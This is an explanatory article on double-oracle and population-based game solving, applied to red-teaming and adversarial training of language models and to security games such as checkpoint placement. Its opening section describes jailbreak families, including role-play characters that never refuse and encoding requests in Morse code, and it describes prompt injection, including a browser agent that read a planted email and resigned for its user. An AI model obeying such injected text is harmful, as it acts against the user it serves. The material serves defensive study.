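# Double-oracle and population-based game solving in adversarial training and red-teaming

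## Attackers, defenders and why answering the latest attack can go in circles

Double-oracle and population-based methods solve contests between two opposed sides when each side has too many possible strategies to list. They keep a growing collection of strategies for each side and train each new strategy against a weighted selection from the other side's collection. Simpler methods train only against the current opponent. Researchers have used double-oracle and population-based methods to plan patrols, to train game-playing programs and, more recently and more loosely, to harden language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. When the methods are applied to language models, the attacker is a person or program looking for inputs that make a model misbehave, and the defender is the model, including any training its developer has given it to resist those inputs.

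Red-teaming is the organised search for such inputs on the developer's behalf. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. People can do it by hand, but they are expensive, and developers have automated much of the work. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an automated form in which an attacker model writes prompts, a target model answers them, and a judge decides whether each answer was harmful. The judge's verdicts can then be used as the reward for training a better attacker.

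The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour. It means little unless one knows how many attempts the attacker had. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only 7 per cent per attempt would produce that figure.

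A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the restrictions on a model's output. NIST sorts handmade jailbreaks into two families. The first exploits a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its safety training, for instance by ordering the model to play a character who never refuses. The second puts the request in a form that the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as Morse code or a language with little text in the training data.

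Prompt injection gives a model instructions that it should not obey. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an attacker model that OpenAI trained to carry out prompt injection, distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, a user tries to override the developer's instructions in a message. In indirect injection, the attack is in a web page, an email or other outside text that the model reads during a task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on a browser agent, a model that operates a web browser for its user. An automated attacker planted an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead.

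Adversarial training uses the findings of red-teaming to defend a model. Developers collect or generate attacks and train the model to handle them properly. This helps, but they need concrete examples of a failure before they can train against it. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a game of cat and mouse, in which developers keep updating their models against newly found weaknesses and attackers keep finding more. Wallace and colleagues write that collections of attacks are limited in size, and that models quickly overfit to the patterns in them while remaining vulnerable to attackers who adapt. For its browser agent, OpenAI trains updated models against its best automated attacker and prioritises the attacks that currently succeed.

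Answering the latest attack is a sensible rule for a team with limited time. Whether it leads to progress depends on which attacks beat which defenders, and a table small enough to check by hand shows how it can fail.

### A game with three attacks and four defenders

Suppose an attacker has three methods, A1 to A3, and a developer can train four versions of a model, D1 to D4. Each entry below is the percentage of single attempts that succeed when the attack in that row is used against the defender in that column. The numbers are invented.

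| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 35 |
| A2 | 70 | 10 | 40 | 35 |
| A3 | 40 | 70 | 10 | 35 |

D1, D2 and D3 are specialists. Each stops one attack almost completely, does moderately well against another and does badly against the third. D4 is a generalist that is not especially strong or weak against any of them.

In game theory, each row and each column is a pure strategy, meaning one definite way of playing. The game is zero-sum because each point of success the attacker gains is a point the defender loses. Actual training is not always exactly zero-sum. Wallace and colleagues, for example, reward their defenders for finishing the user's task as well as for resisting the attack. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. The attacker's best response to D1 is A2, which succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The defender's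 best response to A2 is D2, which lets the attack through 10 per cent of the time.

### The chase

Suppose each side answers the other's latest move. The developer releases D1, and attackers settle on A2. The developer trains against A2 and releases D2, so attackers move to A3, and the developer answers with D3. The attack that works against D3 is A1, and the best response to A1 is D1, the model the developer started with.

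With each patch in this sequence, the developer sees the success rate of the latest attack fall from 70 per cent to 10. But a new attack then succeeds 70 per cent of the time against each release, and after three rounds the developer is back where it started. A team that kept no record of its old models might not notice.

A developer who looks at one attack at a time never chooses D4, because there is always a specialist that lets through only 10 per cent of that attack, while D4 lets through 35. A developer has a reason to choose D4 only when considering all three attacks together, since D4 then lets through an average of 35 per cent and every specialist averages 40.

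Without its last column, the table has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses as its standard example of a non-transitive game. In a transitive game, if strategy *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, then *a* also beats *c*, so one can rank strategies from worst to best. No such ranking exists among A1 to A3 and D1 to D3. Every attack has good and bad match-ups but averages 40 per cent over the specialists, so there is no general strength to build up.

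Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, analysed the same failure in self-play, where an agent trains against its own current version. Self-play assumes that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in a transitive game, where each agent has something like a rating and the higher rating wins, so small gains add up. In a purely cyclic game, each agent's losses exactly offset its wins, and an agent can keep improving against its current opponent indefinitely without any overall gain. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game in the class they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and remark that few games are purely one or the other.

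The theorem is about symmetric games, in which both sides choose from the same set of strategies. Attackers and defenders choose from different sets, but the game becomes symmetric if each contestant fields both an attacker and a defender, so the lesson still applies. For a real system, the important quantity is the size of the cyclic part.

There is little evidence from language models. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of their attacker against nine defender models whose weights stayed fixed, then tried the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always carry over. A cycle needs this kind of specialisation, but specialisation alone does not show that there is one. They also trained one attacker and one defender together, and saw the attacker find a trick, the defender learn to resist it and the attacker move on to something else.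 On its own, this sequence could be the chase from D1 to D3 and back. But when they tested saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the defender, the later attackers were almost uniformly better at breaking all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, an early attack would have become effective again against a later defender. The transitive part therefore seems to have dominated, at least over that run.

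Balduzzi and colleagues caution that a strategy that looks inferior among those found so far may belong to a cycle that nobody has yet observed in full. Someone who has seen only rock and paper, for example, will conclude that paper is simply better. A finite set of saved models cannot rule out such a cycle.

### Mixed strategies and the value of the game

Without D4, the chase continues because each side can see what the other is doing and respond. If the defender has to commit to one specialist first, the attacker picks the matching attack and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If the attacker has to commit to one attack first, the defender picks the matching specialist and the attack succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. The advantage of moving second is therefore 60 percentage points.

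The remedy is to be unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and the defender's simplest one is to choose D1, D2 or D3 with equal probability, with a new draw for each attempt. Attack A1 then succeeds (10 + 40 + 70) / 3 = 40 per cent of the time. A2 and A3 have the same three success rates in a different order, so they also average 40 per cent. If the attacker instead mixes the three attacks equally, it succeeds 40 per cent of the time against each specialist. Since the defender can guarantee a success rate no higher than 40 per cent and the attacker can guarantee one no lower, neither gains from knowing the other's probabilities in advance.

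John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet in this way, provided that the game has two players, is zero-sum and gives each side finitely many pure strategies. Write *M* for the table, *x* for the attacker's probabilities and *y* for the defender's, so that *x*ᵀ*My* is the average success rate when the two mixtures meet. The minimax theorem states that

max over *x* of (min over *y* of *x*ᵀ*My*) = min over *y* of (max over *x* of *x*ᵀ*My*).

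The number on both sides of the equation is the value of the game, the result that each side can secure whatever the other does. A pair of mixtures that secures it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium strategy appeals to a defender because it limits the worst case. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a game-playing program, describes such a strategy as a perfect defence, since even an opponent who plays a best response to it cannot push the average result below the guarantee. That assurance weakens outside two-player zero-sum games. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) explains that when a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, a strategy from one still forms an equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from another, so the defender need not guess which equilibrium the attacker has chosen.

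With D4 back in the game, the defender can concede 35 per cent to every attack, compared with 40 per cent for the even mixture of specialists. No blend of D4 with the specialists does better, because an attacker who mixes A1, A2 and A3 evenly succeeds 35 per cent of the time against D4 and 40 per cent against any specialist. The value of the full game is therefore 35 per cent. At this equilibrium the attacker has to randomise, because a defender who knew that A1 was coming would switch to D1 and concede only 10 per cent. The defender can play D4 every time, even if the attacker knows it.

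Exploitability measures the distance from equilibrium. As used in *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), it is the total that the two sides could gain if each switched to a best response while the other stayed put. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In the table, it equals the success rate of the best attack against the defender's current strategy minus the success rate of the attacker's current strategy against the best defender. When A2 meets D1, this is 70 − 10 = 60. It is still 60 after the developer switches to D2, and it stays at 60 throughout the cycle, even though each patch looks good at the time. For the two even mixtures it is 40 − 35 = 5, because the defender could lower the attack success rate by five points by switching to D4.

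Papers define exploitability differently, so their figures may not be directly comparable. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) calls the sum NashConv and half of it "exploitability". *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* scores each side's strategy separately, by how far its worst-case payoff falls below the value of the game. On that measure, each specialist scores 35, the even mixture 5 and D4 zero.

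If nobody had thought of D4, the even mixtures would have formed an exact equilibrium with an exploitability of zero. Low exploitability therefore shows only that neither side can gain much by switching to another strategy on the list, and no complete list is possible for language models. An attack can be almost any text, and each defender is a model with billions of weights that takes a training run to produce. Because the full table is far too large to write down, the double-oracle algorithm searches for good strategies by starting with a small table and adding best responses to it.

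In the example, randomising among specialists lowers the worst case from 70 per cent to 40, but only while the attacker cannot tell which specialist will answer. Training against all the attacks at once produces D4, a generalist that lowers the worst case to 35 per cent even if the attacker knows it will answer. D4 does better here only because of the numbers chosen for the example. If every attack succeeded against the generalist 45 per cent of the time, the mixture would be the better safeguard, and the theory does not determine which case a real model resembles.

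## The double-oracle loop, step by step

The double-oracle algorithm comes from robot planning. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) considers a robot that must cross a building while staying out of view of sensors hidden by an opponent. The full table for this game has a row for every path and a column for every way of placing the sensors, which makes it far too large to write down. But ordinary route-planning software can find the best single path given the probability of a sensor in each place, and the algorithm solves the whole game by solving a series of such problems.

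A best-response oracle is a procedure that takes any strategy of the opponent, pure or mixed, and returns a pure best response. A pure strategy is always good enough, because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of the payoffs of its pure strategies, and an average cannot exceed the highest of them. The algorithm is called "double" because each side has an oracle.

### One round

The algorithm keeps a list of strategies for each side. Each list can start with one arbitrary entry, or with several that an expert thinks promising. Every round has three steps:

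1. Solve the restricted game, in which each side may use only the strategies on its own list.
2. Ask each oracle for the best response to the other side's mixture from step 1, choosing from all the strategies in the full game.
3. Add the two replies to the lists. If both were there already, stop.

Step 1 is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums. In the notation of the attacker-defender table, *M*ᵢⱼ is the success rate of attack *i* against defender *j*, and *y*ⱼ is the probability of using defender *j*. The defender looks for the mixture with the lowest worst case:

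minimise *z*

subject to Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ ≤ *z* for every attack *i* on the list,

Σⱼ *y*ⱼ = 1, and *y*ⱼ ≥ 0 for every defender *j* on the list.

Each listed attack has one constraint, which keeps its success rate at or below *z*. If the lists hold A1, A2, D1 and D2, the constraints are 10*y*₁ + 40*y*₂ ≤ *z* and 70*y*₁ + 10*y*₂ ≤ *z*, with *y*₁ + *y*₂ = 1. The lowest possible *z* is 30, at *y*₁ = 1/3 and *y*₂ = 2/3, where both attacks succeed equally often.

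The attacker maximises *w* subject to Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*M*ᵢⱼ ≥ *w* for every listed defender. This program is the dual of the defender's, so the two have the same optimal value and solving one also gives the solution to the other.

### What each round proves about the full game

Let *x* and *y* be the attacker's and the defender's mixtures from step 1, and let *V* be the unknown value of the full game. The attacker's oracle searches all attacks, listed or not, for the one that does best against *y*. Call its success rate *u*. A defender who plays *y* never concedes more than *u*, so *V* cannot be higher than *u*. The defender's oracle finds the defender that best resists *x*. If *x* still succeeds at rate *l* against that defender, an attacker who plays *x* is sure of at least *l*, so *V* cannot be lower. In symbols,

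*l* = minⱼ (*x*ᵀ*M*)ⱼ ≤ *V* ≤ maxᵢ (*My*)ᵢ = *u*.

The bounds take almost no extra computation, since the oracles have to find the two replies anyway. The gap *u* − *l* is exactly the exploitability of the pair of mixtures. A later round can give a worse bound than an earlier one, so *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014) describes an implementation that keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound found so far.

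The loop must end, because every round except the last adds at least one pure strategy to a list, and a finite game has only finitely many. With *m* attacks, *n* defenders and one of each at the start, the loop takes at most *m* + *n* − 1 rounds.

Suppose neither oracle returns anything new, so the loop stops. The best attack against *y* is then already on the attacker's list. Because *x* and *y* are an equilibrium of the restricted game, no listed attack does better against *y* than the restricted value *v*, so *u* = *v*. The same argument for the defender gives *l* = *v*. The bounds are equal, so the exploitability is zero and the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the full game, even if the algorithm never evaluated most of the table.

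In practice, users stop when the gap falls below some tolerance. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (2006), McMahan set the tolerance to 0.005 for the robot problem, in which one step costs 1.

### The loop on the three attacks and four defenders

Here is the loop on the table of invented success rates, starting from A1 and D1. All values are percentages.

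| Round | Attacker's mixture | Defender's mixture | Restricted value | Bounds from this round | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | D1 | 10 | 10–70 | A2 |
| 2 | A2 | D1 | 70 | 10–70 | D2 |
| 3 | ⅔ A1, ⅓ A2 | ⅓ D1, ⅔ D2 | 30 | 30–60 | A3 |
| 4 | ⅓ A2, ⅔ A3 | ⅔ D1, ⅓ D2 | 50 | 20–50 | D3 |
| 5 | A1, A2, A3 equally | D1, D2, D3 equally | 40 | 35–40 | D4 |
| 6 | A1, A2, A3 equally | D4 | 35 | 35–35 | nothing |

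In round 1 the attacker's oracle finds A2, but the defender's oracle adds nothing because D1 is already the best response to A1. Round 3 is the first in which both sides mix strategies. The defender plays D1 one third of the time and D2 two thirds of the time, and each of the two listed attacks succeeds 30 per cent of the time against this mixture. The unlisted A3 succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so the upper bound is 60 per cent.

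The restricted value goes from 10 to 70 to 30 to 50 to 40 before settling at 35. While both lists are incomplete, missing attacks push it down and missing defenders push it up, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the game's value. The real bounds narrow more steadily. Round 4 has a worse lower bound than round 3, but the best bounds found by then place the value between 30 and 50.

The double-oracle run first adds A2, D2, A3 and D3, in the same order as the chase. The chase then returns to A1 and D1, but in the double-oracle run all three attacks are on the list and the restricted equilibrium mixes them evenly. The best response to this mixture is D4.

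D4 could only have been added at this point in the run. It is not a best response to any single attack or to any mixture of two, because one of the specialists always holds a two-attack mixture to 30 per cent or less. The developer's oracle was able to return D4 from the start, but it needed the right opponent to train against.

In this example, the algorithm took six rounds, the maximum for a game with three attacks and four defenders, and finished with all seven strategies on its lists. Solving the full table at once would have been quicker.

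### Why it was fast for the robots

McMahan and colleagues tested the method on a map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, which they had set up with overturned tables and boxes for robot laser tag. They divided the map into cells. Each move to a neighbouring cell added 1 to the robot's total cost, and a cell in view of a sensor added between 10 and 20 more, depending on how close the sensor was. The robot could not detect the sensors, so it had to commit to a path in advance. Its goal, like the defender's in the running example, was a low total. Its oracle was Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, applied to the average costs under the opponent's current mixture. The opponent's oracle tried every sensor placement.

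For comparison, they gave the whole game to a commercial solver as one compact linear program, written cell by cell instead of path by path. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible placements, the solver took 8,713 seconds. The double-oracle algorithm took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds, more than 470 times as fast. Some of that difference arose because the solver was running short of memory on the larger problems. On the smallest problem, with 54 by 45 cells and 32 placements, the times were 56.8 and 1.9 seconds, a factor of 30. With 328 placements on the same small grid, the advantage shrank to a factor of 12.

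The loop was fast for two reasons. First, the oracles took little computation. Finding a shortest path is much easier than solving a game, though the robot's oracle still took at least 90 per cent of the running time. Second, the equilibrium had a small support, meaning that it gave positive probability to only a few pure strategies. In one solved example with 32 possible placements, the opponent put 99 per cent of the probability on four of them. The loop has to find only the strategies in the support of some equilibrium, though it may pick up others on the way. It needed no rule to exclude paths with cycles or long detours, since these were never best responses. In the problem with 328 placements, it stopped after 47 rounds, so it can have listed at most 48 of those placements.

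Theory gives some reason to expect small supports. Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Online Double Oracle* that if one side has far fewer strategies than the other and the equilibrium is unique, neither side's support is larger than the shorter list of strategies. A robot facing 32 sensor placements therefore needs to mix at most 32 paths, however many paths the building allows. But the paper also cites a result that in symmetric games with random entries, the expected support is about half of all the strategies. Double oracle has little advantage in such games because it would have to find that half one strategy at a time.

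### Games that take exponentially many rounds

Double oracle can take many iterations even when the equilibrium has a support of one. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves this with the bigger-number game, in which two players each name a whole number from 0 to *n* − 1. If the numbers are equal, nobody scores. Otherwise the player with the bigger number wins one point from the other, or two points if the numbers differ by exactly one. The top number never loses, so the only equilibrium is for both players to name *n* − 1.

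Suppose both lists start with 0. The best response to 0 is 1, which wins two points, while any larger number wins only one. With 0 and 1 on both lists, the restricted equilibrium is for both players to name 1, and the best response to that is 2. Each round adds one more number, so the loop takes about *n* rounds to reach the top. Random starting numbers do not help much, because a quarter of the time both are in the lower half, which leaves about *n*/2 rounds or more.

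This is consistent with the limit of *m* + *n* − 1 rounds, because that limit depends on the size of the table, and a game with short rules can have an enormous table. Zhang and Sandholm have the players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. Keeping score requires tracking only who is ahead and whether the final difference could still be exactly one. The number of states therefore grows in proportion to the number of digits *k*, while the number of pure strategies is 2ᵏ. With 30 digits, the rules would fit in a small diagram, but the loop would need roughly a billion rounds.

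The bigger-number game is transitive, since a higher number always beats a lower one. Keeping old strategies protects against cycling, but this game has no cycles, so answering only the opponent's latest move would make progress just as fast. The speed depends entirely on how far each best response goes beyond the opponent's number. Similarly, a developer whose new defences only just beat the current attacks would not progress any faster by keeping old strategies.

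The two-point bonus matters for the proof because it makes the next number up the only best response. Without it, every bigger number would be equally good, and an oracle choosing among them at random would cover half the remaining distance on average. Zhang and Sandholm's results differ in how much of this kind of bad luck they need:

- The bigger-number game needs no unfavourable tie-breaking. The restricted equilibria and the best responses are unique in every round, and the result holds for random starting strategies.
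- A guessing game, in which one player writes a string of *k* digits and the other tries to match it, needs none either. Its equilibrium spreads over all 2ᵏ strings, so the lists have to hold them all. An approximate solution comes much sooner, after a number of rounds proportional to 1/*ε* for an error of *ε*.
- The version without the bonus, which they set up as a game where both players see the true state, is slow if the oracle always picks the smallest winning number.
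- The last two results concern games in tree form, where each position can arise in only one way. One is not zero-sum, and it needs an unfavourable start and unfavourable choices among restricted equilibria. The other is zero-sum and needs unfavourable best responses as well. It no longer holds if the algorithm rejects replies that fail to improve the score by some minimum amount.

It is an open question whether the algorithm can be this slow on zero-sum games in tree form without unlucky ties. Bošanský and colleagues say nobody knows how to estimate the typical number of rounds in advance. Zhang and Sandholm note that the algorithm tends to converge quickly in practice, and that tens or hundreds of rounds are enough for strong play in games too large to enumerate. The lower bounds rule out a general guarantee of fast convergence, but they don't predict how many rounds a particular game will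 take.

Ties can also do harm in ordinary use. If an opponent's mixture in poker never includes a certain bet, every response to that bet is part of some best response, so the oracle may return a strategy that responds to it absurdly. McMahan points out that such a strategy is a poor addition to later mixtures, when the opponent may start making the bet. His remedy is to mix a small share of a more varied strategy into the opponent's mixture before calling the oracle, so that every situation comes up at least occasionally.

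### Stopping before the end

In a large game, the loop rarely runs until neither oracle has anything to add, and the proof of correctness covers only the last round. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that an extra round can increase exploitability. In its example, both players choose from the same three strategies. The second beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third tie. If both players start with only the first strategy, each could gain 1 by switching to the second, so the exploitability is 2. After one round, both lists also contain the second strategy. Both players now use it all the time because it beats the first, but each could gain 2 by switching to the third, so the exploitability doubles to 4.

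The restricted equilibrium does badly because it is computed only from the strategies on the lists. The same thing happens in round 3 of the attacker-defender run. A developer who stopped there would have a mixture of D1 and D2 that holds every known attack to a 30 per cent success rate, but A3 would succeed against it 60 per cent of the time. This is partly because of the mixture's proportions. Two parts D1 to one part D2 would have held every attack to at most 50 per cent, with no new training.

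McAleer and colleagues' anytime double oracle finds those better proportions. It solves a separate game for each side, in which that side can use only the strategies on its list but the opponent can use any strategy in the full game. Exploitability can never rise from one round to the next, because every earlier mixture remains available as the list grows. In the three-strategy example, it falls from 2 to 4/3, whereas with the ordinary algorithm it rises to 4. However, each side now has to prepare for every possible opponent, which the restricted game was meant to avoid, so the exact method is impractical for very large games.

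According to *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), implementations commonly stop when the restricted value changes by less than some threshold between rounds. This is a weaker test than checking the gap between the bounds. In the bigger-number game with both lists starting at 0, the restricted value is zero in every round, so this rule would end the run after the second round, with both players naming 1 and nearly all the numbers still untried.

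The gap is only as reliable as the oracles. If the attacker's oracle had missed A3 in round 3, the best attack it could report would have succeeded 30 per cent of the time. The computed bounds would have met at 30, and the loop would have stopped with a false certificate. Dinh and colleagues prove that when every reply is within *ε* of the best, the loop ends at a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain more than *ε*. But this requires a known *ε*, which a failed search for a better attack does not provide.

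### Variants with a guaranteed rate

The original algorithm doesn't guarantee how good its answer will be after a given amount of work, beyond the limit set by the size of the table. Several later versions do. They replace the exact solution of each restricted game with a learning rule and measure progress by regret, the difference between a player's total loss and the loss from the best single strategy in hindsight. If both players' average regret goes to zero in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

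A common rule of this kind is multiplicative weights. Each strategy has a weight, the player chooses strategies in proportion to their weights, and after each step the player lowers the weight of every strategy according to the loss it would have suffered. On its own, the rule has to update every strategy in the game. Dinh and colleagues' online double oracle applies it only to the strategies on the list, adds best responses to the opponent's recent average play, and resets the weights to equal whenever the list grows. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the exploitability of the average strategies after *T* steps is at most

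√(*k*₁ ln *k*₁ / 2*T*) + √(*k*₂ ln *k*₂ / 2*T*),

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the final lengths of the two lists. The total number of strategies in the game does not appear in the formula. With 30 strategies on each list, however, it takes about 82,000 steps to guarantee an exploitability below five percentage points. The basic version also calls an oracle at every step, which is reasonable for shortest paths but not for best responses that take hours or days to compute. In the worst case the lists grow to include every strategy anyway.

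Regret-based learning is also useful when you control only one side. It can adapt to an opponent who keeps making the same mistake, whereas an equilibrium strategy does not adjust to exploit the mistake.

How often the loop looks for new strategies also affects how many samples it needs. In *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games*, Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023) studied games that unfold over several moves. An earlier method solves each restricted game to twice the accuracy of the one before, and they found that the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially with the number of decision situations. Looking for best responses at regular intervals instead keeps the growth polynomial.

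In the newest variant, from *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026), a strategy that joins the list gets the weight it would have earned had it been there from the start. This doesn't require replaying earlier rounds, because a strategy's total loss so far depends only on how it does against the opponent's average play. Suppose two strategies have weights of 2 and 1, and a new one gets a weight of 3. The probabilities become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would make all three equal. With this method, exploitability shrinks in proportion to √(*k*/*T*), without the logarithm, provided that the penalty for adding strategies grows no faster than the list. That penalty depends on how much weight new strategies take on arrival. When Wang and colleagues made the oracles imprecise, the method did worse than equal resets on two of the three card games they report in detail.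 A version that gives less weight to history did better, but they chose its setting for each game after seeing the results.

Their guarantee covers only the strategies the search has found. Wang and colleagues divide exploitability into what a player could gain by switching to a listed strategy and the further gain available from unlisted ones. Better learning reduces the first part, but only a new best response can reveal the second. In round 3 of the attacker-defender run, the first part was zero, and the remaining 30 points all came from A3.

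## Double oracle in security games

In a security game, a defender has too few guards, patrols or checkpoints to cover everything, and an attacker chooses where to strike. McMahan's robots faced an easier version of this problem. The costs of the cells along a path added up, so a shortest-path algorithm could find the best route. Interception does not add up this way, because once police stop a car at one checkpoint, a second checkpoint further along its route contributes nothing. This makes the best responses much harder to compute.

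### Checkpoints on the roads of Mumbai

After the terrorist attacks of 2008, the Mumbai police began to schedule a limited number of inspection checkpoints on the city's roads. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) models this task as a zero-sum game on a road map. The attacker starts at one of several sources, such as a landing spot on the coast, and follows any path to any target. The defender places *k* checkpoints on stretches of road. If a checkpoint lies on the attacker's path, the attack fails and both sides score zero. Otherwise, the attacker gains the value of the target and the defender loses the same amount.

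Because this is a two-player zero-sum game, the defender's best mixed strategy is the same whether the attacker knows its probabilities in advance or both sides choose at the same time. The model therefore applies to an attacker who has watched the police for weeks but does not know where today's checkpoints are.

The table is enormous even for a small map. With 20 junctions, a road between every pair and five checkpoints to place, the defender has about 2 billion possible allocations and the attacker has about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ possible paths.

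### Why a probability for each road is not enough

RANGER, an earlier approximate method, avoids the table by deciding only how often each road should have a checkpoint. It estimates the chance of catching an attacker by adding up the checkpoint probabilities of the roads along the attacker's path.

Jain and colleagues show what can go wrong on a map with four roads. Three parallel roads lead from the source to target 1, which is worth 1. A single road continues from there to target 2, which is worth 2. The defender has two checkpoints. Let *a* be the probability of a checkpoint on any given parallel road and *b* the probability of one on the last road. RANGER uses both checkpoints and makes the two targets equally attractive by its own estimate:

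1 − *a* = 2(1 − *a* − *b*)

3*a* + *b* = 2

The solution is *a* = 3/5 and *b* = 1/5. In theory, the defender catches an attacker heading for target 2 with probability 4/5, and the attacker's expected payoff is 2/5 for either target.

No real schedule achieves this. Whenever one checkpoint is on the last road, the other must be on a parallel road, so an attacker who takes that parallel road to target 2 meets both. RANGER's sum counts this interception twice. The table compares RANGER's probabilities, spread evenly over the possible allocations, with the optimal mixture.

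| | RANGER's probabilities | Optimal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair of parallel roads | 4/15 | 2/9 |
| Each parallel road together with the last road | 1/15 | 1/9 |
| Chance of interception before target 1 | 3/5 | 5/9 |
| Chance of interception before target 2 | 11/15 | 7/9 |
| Attacker's gain from target 1 | 2/5 | 4/9 |
| Attacker's gain from target 2 | 8/15 | 4/9 |

Against the optimal mixture, the attacker can get at most 4/9, or about 0.44. Against RANGER's mixture, the attacker chooses target 2 and gets 8/15, or about 0.53. Jain and colleagues state that the defender can do no better than −4/5 under RANGER, but −4/5 is the worst case. It occurs when the checkpoint on the last road always appears with one on the same parallel road, and the attacker takes that parallel road. The defender's loss can range from 8/15 to 4/5 depending on which checkpoints appear together, even when the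 probabilities *a* and *b* stay the same.

The error has no upper limit. If target 2 is worth 1,000, RANGER estimates that the defender catches 99.95 per cent of the attackers heading for it. The true figure is at most about 83 per cent, so the attacker's expected payoff is more than 166. A defender who always blocked the last road and put the other checkpoint on a random parallel road would hold that payoff to 2/3.

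### Two hard oracles

Jain and colleagues' algorithm, RUGGED, avoids the double counting by mixing over whole allocations. It runs the double-oracle loop with paths as the attacker's strategies and sets of *k* roads as the defender's. Let *t*ᵢ be the value of the target at the end of path *i*, and let *c*ᵢⱼ be 1 if allocation *j* blocks that path and 0 otherwise. The table entry for path *i* against allocation *j* is then *t*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢⱼ), and the linear program for the restricted game has the same form as before.

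The defender's oracle receives the attacker's probabilities *x*ᵢ and looks for the *k* roads that block the most valuable traffic. It sets λₑ to 1 for each road *e* that gets a checkpoint, and *b*ᵢ to 1 for each path that this blocks:

maximise Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*t*ᵢ*b*ᵢ

subject to *b*ᵢ ≤ the sum of λₑ over the roads on path *i*,

Σₑ λₑ ≤ *k*, with each λₑ either 0 or 1 and each *b*ᵢ between 0 and 1.

For each target, the attacker's oracle looks for the path that the defender's current mixture is least likely to block. Dijkstra's algorithm can miss this path because the risk a road adds depends on the roads before it. If one allocation covers two roads on the path, its probability must count only once. The oracle instead uses a yes-or-no variable for each road and another variable for each listed allocation. An allocation's variable must equal 1 if the path uses any road that the allocation covers.

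Both problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Jain and colleagues prove this by showing that the defender's oracle could solve set cover, the problem of choosing *k* sets that together contain every element of a collection, and that the attacker's oracle could decide whether a logical formula can be true. Solvers for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs with some whole-number variables, still handle many large cases well.

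On a map of southern Mumbai with 252 junctions and about 600 roads, RUGGED found the exact equilibrium for one checkpoint in 17 seconds on a desktop computer. With four checkpoints, the game has at least 10¹² paths and about 10¹⁰ allocations, and solving it took nine and a half hours. The oracles took nearly all the time, as they had with the robots. The bounds were useful well before the algorithm finished. On an artificial network of 50 junctions, the gap between them fell to 1 per cent of the highest possible target value after about 210 rounds, while the exact solution took 310.

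RANGER's error was also large on realistic maps. On a 45-junction part of Mumbai, with targets worth 500 on average, it gave a suboptimal answer in 90 per cent of trials and lowered the defender's payoff by 215 on average. Jain and colleagues concluded that RANGER was unfit for deployment, but wrote that RUGGED would need further work before the city could use it.

### From the southern tip to the whole city

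Jain, Conitzer and Tambe (2013), in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*, removed most of the delay with an algorithm called SNARES. Its main idea is that a reply only has to be better than the strategies on the list, not the best possible. The defender's quick search is greedy. It puts a checkpoint on the road that carries the most valuable unblocked traffic, crosses off the paths this blocks, and repeats. Extra checkpoints bring diminishing benefits, and for such problems a standard theorem guarantees that the greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the largest possible reduction in loss. The attacker's quick search, a version of Dijkstra's algorithm that remembers which allocations it has already counted, has no such guarantee.

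SNARES calls the slow exact oracle only when the quick search finds no better strategy, so the final check is still exact, up to a small tolerance. On random 50-junction maps, the attacker needed the exact oracle in 16 per cent of rounds and the defender in fewer than 2 per cent. The average time fell from 330 seconds to 4.5 seconds.

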